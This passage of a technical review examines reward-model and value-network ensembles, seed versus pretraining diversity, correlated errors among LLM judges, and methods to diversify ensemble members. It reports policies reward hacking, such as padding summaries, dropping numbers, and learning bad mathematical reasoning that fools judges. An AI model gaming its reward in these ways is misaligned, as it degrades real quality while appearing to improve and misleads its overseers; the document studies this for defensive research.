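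The formula also depends on where zero is set on the score scale. If two answers both score −2, with variances of 1 and 4, the exponents are −2/b and −0.5/b, so the policy favours the answer with the higher variance. Taking the minimum would normally favour the other answer. As motivation, Banerjee and Gopalan show ten identically trained reward models giving very different scores to one answer about the creators of Superman. Part of that spread may be harmless, because reward models trained on comparisons can each have a different zero for the same prompt.

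### Hundreds of value networks

The minimum of an ensemble has been used for longer in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed record of past actions and cannot try new ones. A value network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in situation s. Training pushes the policy towards actions with high estimates, including unfamiliar ones that the network overrates, much as training a language model against a reward model exploits the reward model's errors.

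Earlier methods often took the lower of two estimates, usually alongside other safeguards. An and colleagues dropped the other safeguards and added networks. Each network learns to predict the target

reward received + γ · min { Q₁(s′, a′), …, Q_N(s′, a′) }

where s′ is the next situation, a′ the policy's next action and γ a discount on later rewards. (Their version also includes a small bonus for varied actions.) They tested it on 18 datasets of simulated robot movement, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Two networks averaged 16.2 and larger ensembles 84.5, while their runs of the leading earlier method averaged 73.7.

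On some datasets five networks or fewer were enough, but a one-legged hopping robot needed between 200 and 500. An and colleagues traced this to the slopes of the networks. Near a recorded action a, all the networks give about the same value, because they trained on it. For a small step of size k in direction w, network j predicts

Qⱼ(s, a + kw) ≈ Q(s, a) + k · (w · gⱼ)

where gⱼ is its gradient, the direction in which its estimate rises fastest. The networks can disagree about the new action only if their gradients differ. If the gradients are nearly parallel, there are directions in which the estimates hardly spread at all, and the minimum barely penalises a step that way.

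If two networks' gradients have length 1 and point 20 degrees apart, a step of size 1 midway between them raises both estimates, and therefore the minimum, by 0.98. If the gradients are 120 degrees apart, a step of that size can raise the minimum by at most 0.5. With three gradients spaced evenly around a circle, no step can raise all three estimates, so the policy gains nothing by leaving the recorded action.

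An and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training of the networks:

η/(N − 1) · (sum of gᵢ · gⱼ over all pairs of different networks)

with the gradients scaled to length 1 and η setting the strength. The penalty pushes the gradients apart at recorded actions. With it, fewer than 50 networks were enough for the hopping robot, and the average score over the 18 datasets was 85.2. It helped most where data were scarce. On a task in which a robotic hand manipulates a pen, with only 5,000 recorded steps, the plain minimum scored 9.5, the version with the penalty 52.1, and simple imitation of the recordings 25.8. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the plain minimum as often needing a large ensemble to perform stably.

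The penalty applies whether or not the networks were right to agree, so forcing their gradients apart can hide an unfamiliar action that really is better. The method also does not transfer directly to text, because a policy cannot change text by arbitrarily small steps, as it can the force on a robot's joint.

### Why the members must learn separately

All the networks in An and colleagues' method learn from one shared, pessimistic target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found that shared targets can make the final estimates too high. They analysed very wide networks, with the mean minus one standard deviation as the cautious estimate. With shared targets, the total penalty is a weighted sum of the spreads of the estimates at successive steps. The weights depend on how the network generalises from one situation to another, and some can be negative. For example,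 spreads of 1 and 3 with weights of 1 and −0.5 give a total penalty of −0.5, which raises the estimate instead of lowering it.

If each network learns from its own estimates instead, errors accumulate separately in each one. The cautious estimate then subtracts the standard deviation across the networks, which is never negative, so it cannot add a bonus. With shared targets, by contrast, 221 of 1,000 simulations with simple linear models produced a bonus somewhere, even after the researchers had excluded cases in which training would not converge.

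Switching from shared to separate targets took two lines of code. In a hard set of tasks, a four-legged robot must cross a maze after learning only from recordings of aimless runs. On the two largest mazes, policies trained against 64 networks with separate targets scored 72.6 and 71.4, and those trained against four scored 46.8 and 58.2. Policies with shared targets failed completely, whether the target was the minimum or the mean minus a standard deviation. On simpler robot tasks, the shared minimum matched separate targets with four networks, but with 64 it did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets. This seems at odds with An and colleagues' success with hundreds of networks on similar tasks, though they varied the number of networks by dataset.

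Reward models trained on human comparisons do not learn from one another's estimates, so this fault does not arise in Coste and colleagues' ensembles. It could arise if developers trained several networks to predict the future value of a half-finished answer and used the lowest prediction as the training target for all of them.

Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried ensembles that needed less compute, including one with several heads on a shared network. These were competitive on the simpler tasks, but with most settings they failed on the mazes. The three heads used by Ahmed and colleagues did as well as separate reward models, but only on one dataset of instructions.

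Each of the separate value networks also started with all its weights random, an advantage most reward model ensembles lack. An and colleagues' networks started the same way, but on some tasks their gradients were still so similar that the minimum worked only with hundreds of networks.

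## How much diversity random seeds produce

Developers usually build reward models by fine-tuning an existing language model, so the members of an ensemble start out almost identical. The idea that new random seeds are enough to diversify an ensemble comes from networks trained from scratch, and it may not hold for these reward models.

### Networks trained from scratch

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained several networks on the same data with different random starting weights and data orders, then combined their predictions. The traditional way to make ensemble members differ was bagging, which trains each member on a random resample containing only about 63% of the distinct examples. Bagging made their results worse, and random starting weights and shuffled data were enough without it. They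 recommended five members, the number most reward model experiments have used since. Their ensembles were also less confident on inputs unlike the training data, as reward models would need to be under the minimum rule.

The method's learned variances do not carry over to standard reward models. Each network in the method predicted a variance along with its answer, and on a small regression problem this gave better uncertainty estimates than the spread of plain predictions. A standard reward model outputs only a score, so the spread of scores is an ensemble's only measure of uncertainty.

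In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) investigated why random starts work so well. They trained image classifiers from different starting weights and found that the final weights of any two were nearly at right angles and that their predictions differed widely. They also made variants of a single trained network, for example by taking earlier checkpoints from its training run or by moving its final weights in random directions. Some variants had weights far from the original's but still made similar predictions. At the same accuracy, independently trained networks disagreed more than variants did, and the gap widened with harder datasets and more powerful networks.

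A fine-tuned reward model falls somewhere between these cases because it has its own training run, like an independent network, but starts near the other ensemble members, like a variant.

### A hundred copies of BERT

The best evidence that fine-tuning seeds alone can matter comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the seed. On ordinary test sentences, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

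They then tested the runs on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. It fails when subject and object swap places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The training data did not determine whether a run would learn this shortcut, so accuracy on such swaps depended on the seed. The best run was right 66% of the time, the worst 0%, and the average 19%.

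The same experiment also shows that changing the seed leaves many errors in place. All 100 runs mislabelled the same 526 of the 9,815 ordinary test examples. Each run got about 1,570 wrong in total, so roughly a third of its mistakes were common to every run. McCoy and colleagues think that some of those 526 labels are themselves wrong. On the new sentences, performance was reasonably consistent across runs in five of six categories. Every run did badly on some constructions. For passives such as "the senators were helped by the managers", which does not imply that the senators helped the managers, the best run was right 4% of the time and the average run 1%.

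If the verdict "it follows" counts as a high score, an ensemble of five under the minimum rule blocks a wrong inference when at least one member rejects it. For swaps, five runs would block about 65% (1 − 0.81⁵) if their successes were independent, and fewer if they tended to succeed on the same sentences. For passives, five average runs could block only about 5%, even if no two succeeded on the same sentence. Ordinary test accuracy would not distinguish errors that some runs avoid from errors that nearly all runs make.

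McCoy and colleagues kept most of the starting weights the same across runs, and they conjectured that repeating the pretraining as well would produce even more variation.

### Why fine-tuned reward models may differ less

Pretraining gives every member the same internal features, and fine-tuning mostly changes how a network uses them. Sharing a pretrained model also seems to keep the members' weights close together. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) relied on this in *WARM*, where they fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model and averaged each weight across them to make a single network. Averaging weights fails for networks trained from scratch, even if they start from the same random weights. But the merged reward model ranked new summaries about as accurately as the average of the separate models' scores.

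A short calculation shows when the two kinds of averaging should agree. Suppose two models have weights φ + δ and φ − δ, where φ is their midpoint. If δ is small, their scores for an output are approximately

r(φ + δ) ≈ r(φ) + g · δ

r(φ − δ) ≈ r(φ) − g · δ

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. The average of the two scores is then r(φ), which is the score from the averaged weights. The scores themselves differ by 2(g · δ), so the models can disagree about an output only to the extent that its score is sensitive to the weights on which they differ. The success of weight averaging fits this picture, although similar accuracy does not prove that the individual scores match.

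Ramé and colleagues paired reward models that differed in data order, learning rate or starting checkpoint. Combining two models gained little accuracy on summaries from unfamiliar policies, where single models and pairs all scored between about 75.8% and 76.5%. In reinforcement learning, the researchers averaged the scores of only two reward models because of the compute required, and the policy still began reward hacking early. Merging the weights of six or ten models delayed reward hacking much longer.

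Their explanation for the advantage of merging uses a simplified two-layer model, in which a feature that a fraction p of training runs learn is scaled by p when developers average the models' scores, but by p² when they average the models' weights. A quirk that one run in five learns therefore keeps 20% of its influence in an ordinary ensemble and 4% in a merged network. A feature that every run learns keeps all of its influence either way, so merging cannot fix a mistake that all the runs share.

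Diversity also depends on whether training runs end in the same basin, not only on how close their weights are. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes earlier work in which, after an early point in training, different data orders led to the same basin, which can leave an ensemble with little diversity. McCoy's fine-tuned copies of BERT did not all share a basin, even though fine-tuning starts long after pretraining has begun. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the runs that used sentence structure were in a separate basin from those that relied on shared words. Different fine-tuning seeds can therefore sometimes lead to different solutions, but 100 seeds may produce only a few distinct ones.

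### Whether disagreement marks the errors

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether an ensemble of fine-tuned reward models disagrees most where its members are most wrong. They started each member from the same pretrained language model with a new random last layer, then fine-tuned all of its weights. For each member, they also randomly gave every comparison in the training data either double weight or none, with equal probability. This should make the members more diverse than changing only the fine-tuning seed would.

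The researchers tested whether ensemble disagreement could help choose which comparisons people should label. Using a 417-million-parameter model, they repeatedly drew 16 unlabelled pairs of summaries and got a human label for the pair the ensemble disagreed on most, until they had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen pairs. Two other selection methods did no better. Christiano and colleagues had used a similar method in 2017 and improved learning on about three quarters of their robot and video game tasks.

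Choosing which pairs to label could fail for other reasons, for example if all the pairs are about equally informative, so Gleave and Irving measured the errors directly. They trained one reward model on all the human data, used it to label a new training set, and trained ensembles on those labels. This gave them the correct probability for every pair. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. The higher correlation accounts for only 13% of the variation in error. Varying the data made no significant difference.

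They suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model. They also conjectured that staying close to the pretrained model makes learning efficient but reduces diversity. They tested neither idea because they had no ensemble built from several pretrained models to compare.

The correlation can also be low because uncertainty is spread evenly over the test pairs, even if the members differ. If their errors are independent and equally large, on average, for every pair of summaries, disagreement varies only by chance and its correlation with error is zero, although averaging the members would remove most of the error. Gleave and Irving tested ordinary summaries, not outputs from a policy trained to score highly, so their result is good evidence against using disagreement to find errors among ordinary summaries but weaker evidence about what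 an ensemble does under optimisation. The correlation was still rising at 42 members, so they also thought that thousands might be enough.

### Five pretraining seeds by five fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues ran a comparison that could test the conjecture. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), then fine-tuned each pretrained model with five seeds. This produced 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually accurate summaries of news articles.

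The 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar data but differed much more when used to select outputs. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% if they did not. Random picks would match 1.6% of the time. For the smallest models, the figures were 59% and 30%.

Eisenstein and colleagues also had the other models score each pick. On average, the model that made the choice scored it at 2.88, models with the same pretraining seed at 2.63, and models with different pretraining seeds at 2.35. A random summary scored 0.67. These numbers allow an estimate of how much each kind of seed contributes. Write a score as

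r = q + p + f

where all 25 models share q, models with the same pretraining seed share p, and f belongs to one fine-tuning run. If the parts are independent and normally distributed, each part contributes to the height of a selected score in proportion to its variance. The model that made the choice puts its pick 2.21 above a random summary. Models with the same pretraining seed see only the contribution of q and p, which is 1.96. The rest see only that of q, which is 1.68. So f accounts for 0.25 of the 2.21 (11%), p for 0.28 (13%) and q for the remaining 76%.

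This simple model passes two checks. It predicts that two of the largest models would prefer the same one of two summaries 84.7% of the time with a shared pretraining seed and 77.4% without. The measured rates were 85.9% and 78.1%. It also predicts how well ensembles should do. Averaging five fine-tuning seeds divides the variance of f by five and leaves p alone, while averaging five pretraining seeds divides both by five. The selected answer's q is proportional to

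variance of q / √(variance of the ensemble's score)

This gives the gain from fine-tuning seeds as a share of the gain from pretraining seeds. The last column of the table shows the same share measured with Eisenstein and colleagues' evaluator model, which was not used in the estimates.

| Task and reward model size | Variance shared by all | Due to pretraining seed | Due to fine-tuning seed | Predicted share of gain | Measured share of gain |
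|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220M | 80% | 15% | 6% | 25% | 21% |
| Reddit summaries, 770M | 74% | 19% | 8% | 26% | 23% |
| Reddit summaries, 3B | 76% | 13% | 11% | 43% | 45% |
| Assistant, 220M | 78% | 14% | 8% | 33% | 38% |
| Assistant, 770M | 79% | 11% | 10% | 44% | 41% |
| Assistant, 3B | 81% | 8% | 11% | 56% | 60% |

(Some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Fine-tuning seeds thus produced real diversity, but in five of the six cases pretraining seeds added a larger amount on top of it. The contribution of fine-tuning seeds grew with the size of the reward model, but it is unknown whether it keeps growing beyond 3 billion parameters. The large part of the scores that the reward models share includes both the true reward and any shared error, and the two cannot be separated using the scores alone.

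The win rates show the same pattern. These are the percentages of Reddit posts for which the evaluator preferred the best of 64 summaries to one from the starting policy:

| Scores used for selection | 220M | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 68.5 | 79.2 | 85.3 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 70.0 | 81.4 | 87.3 |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 72.1 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 72.7 | 84.1 | 88.3 |

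The minimum did slightly better than the mean with the smallest models and worse with the larger ones. With the largest models and different fine-tuning seeds, the minimum reached 86.8%. The kind of seed mattered more than the choice between minimum and mean with these models, since the minimum over pretraining seeds beat the mean over fine-tuning seeds. On the assistant task, the minimum did worse than the mean at every size. With the smallest models and different fine-tuning seeds, it won 72.5% of comparisons, no better than a single reward model (72.7%).

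Best-of-64 is at most 3.2 nats from the starting policy, which is light optimisation, and the mean should do well when errors are moderate. Reinforcement learning went much further. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each weight of the KL penalty. With the smallest reward models on the assistant task, the evaluator's average scores were:

| KL penalty weight | Single reward model | Fine-tuning seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean |
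|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The single model collapsed first, followed by the fine-tuning ensemble. The pretraining ensemble lasted longest, but it had also passed its peak. On Reddit summaries with the smallest reward models, all three collapsed at a weight of 0.01, to −1.78 for the single model, −1.31 for the fine-tuning ensemble and −0.82 for the pretraining ensemble.

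With the largest reward models, the type of seed sometimes hardly mattered. At the same weight of 0.01 on Reddit summaries, the single model reached 1.73, the fine-tuning ensemble 2.36 and the pretraining ensemble 2.37, with both ensembles using the mean. The published reinforcement learning tables do not include the minimum. The closest rule to it is the mean minus a standard deviation, which lowered the fine-tuning ensemble to 2.17 and raised the pretraining ensemble to 2.40. With the smallest models on the assistant task, at a weight of 0.025, the same rule raised the fine-tuning ensemble from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered the pretraining ensemble from 1.22 to 0.64. Subtracting a standard deviation therefore did not reliably help, even when there was a lot of over-optimisation to prevent.

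The evaluator was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it might have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation for the largest models with PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2 also rated ensembles above single models. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds were significantly better at choosing among Reddit summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on the assistant task.

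### Errors that no seed removed

Ensembles helped little when policies were trained to write factually accurate news summaries, and it hardly mattered which seed varied. All the reward models gave high scores to short summaries with few details, which leave less to get wrong. Every policy therefore wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, whether it was trained with any one member or with the ensemble of all five pretraining seeds.

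On the other tasks, policies trained on the ensemble's mean score overused lists and wrote much longer Reddit summaries. The longest passage that a summary copied word for word from the post also doubled in length. Raters had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying in the comparisons, and training greatly exaggerated both preferences. Lists, however, were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the models must have learned to reward them from something else, perhaps from features that often accompany lists.

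The list result is also less uniform than the others. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy on each member separately, the share of lists reached about half for three of the five. The other two reward models may have scored lists lower. If so, their scores would have had little effect on the mean, but taking the minimum might have discouraged lists. The experiment did not test the minimum. For length and missing numbers, all five members moved the policy in the same direction, so taking the minimum is less likely to help.

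Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction, which would explain these failures even if the members do so by different amounts. Suppose each sentence added to a summary is worth 1 point up to five sentences and nothing after that, but the training summaries are all shorter than five sentences. Three members have learned to give 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 points per sentence. At 20 sentences their scores are 16, 20 and 24, while the true reward is 5. The disagreement grows with length, but the lowest score rises too, so a policy trained to maximise that score would still write longer and longer summaries. At least one member would have to stop rewarding extra length to prevent this.

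### Useful diversity or noise

Large differences in score do not prove that an ensemble has the kind of diversity that helps. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) examine the ten reward models that disagreed about the Superman answer. On four sets of benchmark answers, the variance of the ten scores was typically above 3 and reached 14. Scores can differ only because the models have different zero points, so they also measured the gap between each model's scores for the preferred and the rejected answer. This gap also varied substantially across the models, and they conclude that the models had learned meaningfully different preferences.

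The ten models are ten heads on one network. Banerjee and colleagues partly trained a single reward model of about 2 billion parameters, attached nine more heads, froze everything else, and trained only the heads' 20,480 weights. All the heads receive the same features of an answer, so they can differ only in how they weight those features.

Much of their disagreement may also be left over from their random starting weights. The learning rate began at 0.00001 and fell towards zero over 2,060 steps. The optimiser moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a weight could travel about 0.01 in total. Random weights in a layer of this size typically start at around 0.01 to 0.02. If training did not fully overwrite these starting values, part of the spread reflects them instead of differences in what the models learned from the comparisons, and that part would be a poor guide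 to which scores are wrong.

A policy experiment gives some evidence that the disagreement was useful. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 small policies with an ordinary KL penalty and 80 with that penalty multiplied by the variance of the scores. A larger reward model rated 29% of the ordinary policies below the starting policy, compared with 5% of the variance-weighted ones, and the average reward was about the same in both groups. But the variances were mostly above 3, which made the second penalty several times heavier overall. A uniformly heavier penalty might have made the policies just as consistent, so the result does not show that the disagreement identified the right answers to penalise.

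Even differences in accuracy between seeds can come largely from which examples happen to be in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs, but an estimated 0.21 with unlimited test examples. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality, which the paper links to unstable fine-tuning. A member from a bad run differs from the others, but under the minimum rule its low scores can cause good answers to be rejected.

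### Why the studies disagree

Coste and colleagues found that ensembles built from five fine-tuning seeds almost eliminated over-optimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that even ensembles built from five pretraining seeds did not. Differences in how the studies were designed explain much of this disagreement.

Coste's labels came from a model, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons, which can contain mistakes that every ensemble member learns. Eisenstein's group also looked for specific changes in the policies' outputs that may not show up in an average score.

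The choice of evaluator matters for the same reason. In reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's judgements revealed more reward hacking than those of an evaluator trained on the same comparisons as the reward models. An evaluator that supplied the reward models' training labels, as in Coste's work, is even less likely to expose errors the models learned from those labels.

The studies also differ in how far the policy moved from its starting point, though not always in the same direction. Coste's best-of-n tests reached 8.4 nats, compared with 3.2 in Eisenstein's, and still showed little over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues went further. They trained for 20,000 steps at each penalty weight, long enough to settle near the best policy for that weight, while Coste's main runs lasted 3,000. Ramé and colleagues let their policies reach KL divergences in the hundreds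 and also saw an ensemble fail, although theirs had only two members. A few seeds seem able to delay over-optimisation, and a short or strongly penalised run may end before it appears.

Eisenstein's models are now several generations old, but a newer experiment suggests that better models alone do not solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems. The reward was the average log-probability that four language models from different developers assigned to the answer "Yes" when judging a solution. Accuracy improved at first. With longer training, it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, because the policy had learned patterns of bad reasoning that most of the evaluators rated highly.

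These evaluators differed far more than reward models with different seeds do. The minimum might still have done better than the average, because a solution that fooled most of the evaluators did not necessarily fool all of them. If three evaluators are certain that a solution is right and the fourth gives it a 1% chance, averaging the log-probabilities gives the same score as if all four had given it 32%, while the minimum is 1%. But one of the four evaluators was the policy itself, which changed as it trained, and *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* does not report how often the other three were all fooled at once.

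## Ways to get more diversity than seeds give

Besides changing the seed, developers can give the ensemble members different comparisons, different raters or different pretrained models. They can also change the training method to make the members differ more. Some of these methods take few more resources than changing the seed, but each leaves some errors that all the members share.

### Different comparisons and different raters

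The simplest change is to train each member on a different part of the data. Coste and colleagues avoided this because it weakens each member. Gleave and Irving reweighted the data at random instead and found no significant gain.

Random splits do little about mistakes that come from the raters. Suppose raters wrongly prefer the longer of two summaries 80% of the time, and a developer randomly splits 10,000 of these comparisons among five members. Each member gets 2,000, of which roughly 78% to 82% are wrong, so all five learn to favour length. If the data contain only 25 such comparisons, five for each member, there is about a 26% chance that at least one member gets mostly correct ones. Splitting can therefore keep some members from learning a mistake that is rare in the data, but they will all learn one that most raters make in thousands of comparisons.

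Dividing the data by rater works better if some raters are consistently right. If four raters in five have the length bias and each member learns from one randomly chosen rater, an ensemble of five has a 67% chance of including at least one unbiased member. If 99 raters in 100 have the bias, the chance falls to 5%. However, one rater seldom labels enough comparisons to train a reward model, and many datasets do not record which rater made each choice.

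Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a method that needs only the share of raters who preferred each answer. They give each ensemble member a weight. For every comparison, they aim for the members that score an answer higher to have a share of the total weight equal to the share of raters who preferred that answer.

The researchers build the ensemble one member at a time. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The first member learns to score A higher, and since it has all the weight, the ensemble's share for A is 100%, which is 30 points too high. The second member trains on this error of −0.3, which pushes it towards scoring B higher. They then refit the weights, ideally to 0.7 and 0.3, and train a third member on the remaining error across all the comparisons. Each member requires one more round of fine-tuning.

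A perfect match is computationally hard to find, but a good one does not need many members. If k equally weighted members copied k raters drawn at random, the squared error on a comparison would average at most 1/(4k), which is 0.01 for 25 members.

Halpern and colleagues fitted an ensemble of eight models based on Llama-3-8B to each of four datasets. They compared the ensembles with the best possible single model, which always sides with the majority and so has a squared error of 0.09 on a 70–30 comparison. On new prompts, two to four members were enough to beat that model in many cases, and the gains tapered off at around six. The method needs comparisons with several labels each, and these are scarce. For Reddit summaries, the researchers had only 3,217.

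To measure how much the ensemble members agreed, the researchers had each one rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts. They then computed the rank correlation between members, where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones. They describe the members as only loosely correlated. Agreement was highest on the Reddit summaries, the smallest of the datasets.

Such an ensemble can preserve a minority view that ordinary training would average out. If 30% of raters recognise that a summary is padded, members with about 30% of the weight should too, and under the minimum rule one of them is enough to block it. But no member will learn to recognise padding that every rater misses. Halpern and colleagues also tested the match between members and raters only on ordinary answers, not on the output of a policy optimised against the ensemble.

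Much of the disagreement may also be a matter of taste. When the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five members all chose cautious, neutral answers, which differed mainly in length and emphasis. Taking the minimum over these members would penalise an answer for being longer than some people like, which does nothing to prevent reward hacking.

### Different base models

Language models from different developers differ in training text, design and fine-tuning history, as well as starting weights. Many such models already exist, so developers can build varied reward models from them without paying for pretraining. These reward models may still make similar mistakes.

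*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Wrong answers picked at random would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer or an architecture each raised agreement by seven or eight percentage points, but pairs that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often.

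Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, or from wrong options that are more tempting than others. A third test is closer to what reward models do. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the results with their own ratings. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, an ensemble of any size would have at most about 1.5 effective members. The true correlation is probably lower, because noise in the human ratings inflates the measured one.

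Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two models with the same accuracies would show if their mistakes were unrelated. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. If this trend continues, combining models from different developers will add less diversity as models improve.

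Goel and colleagues also had nine language models judge the answers of 39 others. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for accuracy. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions). So the members of an ensemble should differ from the policy as well as from one another. If they share the policy's misconceptions, they will reward its ordinary mistakes even before it is optimised against them.

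*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for the effective number of members to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first two tasks below, the models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they choose the more likely of two explanations, and in the fourth, the better of two answers to a prompt.

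| Task | Average error correlation | Effective votes out of 9 | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference (MNLI) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence inference (SNLI) | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Preferences (RewardBench) | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Using judges from different model families hardly helped. On MNLI, two judges from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for two from different families, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's effective number of votes to 1.9. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

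These are majority votes, but the minimum rule depends on how often all the judges are wrong together. On MNLI, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while Kohli's model of independent judges predicted less than one. Requiring unanimity did improve reliability. The judges were wrong on 9% of the 319 items where they all gave the same verdict, compared with 28% for majority votes over all items. But independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts, and unanimity left more than two thirds of the items without a verdict.

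The correct label in the three inference tasks was the one most of 100 human raters chose. Kohli deliberately included items that divided the raters, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority answers. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the raters agreed, the nine judges did better but were still worth only 2.7 votes. Ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, so new raters may be a better source of diversity than new language models.

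A higher figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions that had since been settled. The errors of any two models had a correlation of between 0.74 and 0.82. This is weak evidence of shared mistakes, because the error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters predict events that each have a 50% chance, and their probabilities miss 50% by about ten points, independently of each other. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.96, because both are measured against the same outcomes.

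The most direct evidence still comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, in which a policy's mathematics accuracy collapsed even when its reward combined the scores of four judges from different developers. The combined reward was smoother than a single judge's. With a single judge, the policy had learned to repeat its final answer and insist that no other conclusion was possible. The researchers compare this to acquiescence bias, people's tendency to answer yes whatever the question. All four judges answered the same question, "Is the answer correct?", so a shared tendency to agree would have affected them all. The combined reward was the mean of their scores, so the result does not show whether taking the minimum would have prevented the collapse.

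### Members trained to disagree

The methods so far vary the members' data or starting points, but members can also be rewarded directly for differing from each other. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which could fit the labels perfectly by learning to recognise either the animal or the background.

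Their method, DivDis, trains several heads on one shared network and needs a second set of photographs without labels, some of which show unusual combinations such as a cow on sand. It works as follows:

1. Each head learns to predict the labels of the labelled photographs.
2. Each head also makes predictions for the unlabelled photographs. A penalty on the mutual information between every pair of heads makes their predictions there as close to independent as possible.
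3. A smaller penalty keeps each head's overall mix of labels realistic, so that no head can become independent of the others by calling every unlabelled photograph a cow.
4. A person labels a few of the photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the developers keep the head that gets the most of them right.

Mutual information measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's. If two heads each predict "cow" half the time, it is log 2, or 0.69, whether they always agree or always disagree, because either way one prediction reveals the other. This is why Lee and colleagues do not simply reward disagreement. A head that reversed another's predictions would disagree with it everywhere while using the same feature. If the unlabelled set contains all four combinations of animal and background in equal numbers, a head that recognises animals and one that recognises backgrounds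 have a mutual information of zero, the lowest possible value.

A DivDis training step takes about twice the usual computation because the network processes both a labelled and an unlabelled batch. In tests where two features fitted the labels equally well, DivDis with four labels from the new setting outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

The method depends on the unlabelled examples. If they contained only cows on grass and camels on sand, the animal head and the background head would agree on all of them, and their mutual information would be 0.69. The heads could then lower the penalty only by misclassifying some photographs. If one photograph in ten showed an unusual combination, the mutual information would still be 0.37 when one head had correctly learned the animal and the other the background, so the penalty would keep pushing their predictions apart.

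For reward models, the unlabelled examples would have to include the kinds of output that an optimised policy produces. Developers could collect some by optimising a policy against an initial reward model. But the ensemble members might still disagree about a distinction that doesn't matter, because text has far more features than a photograph of a cow.

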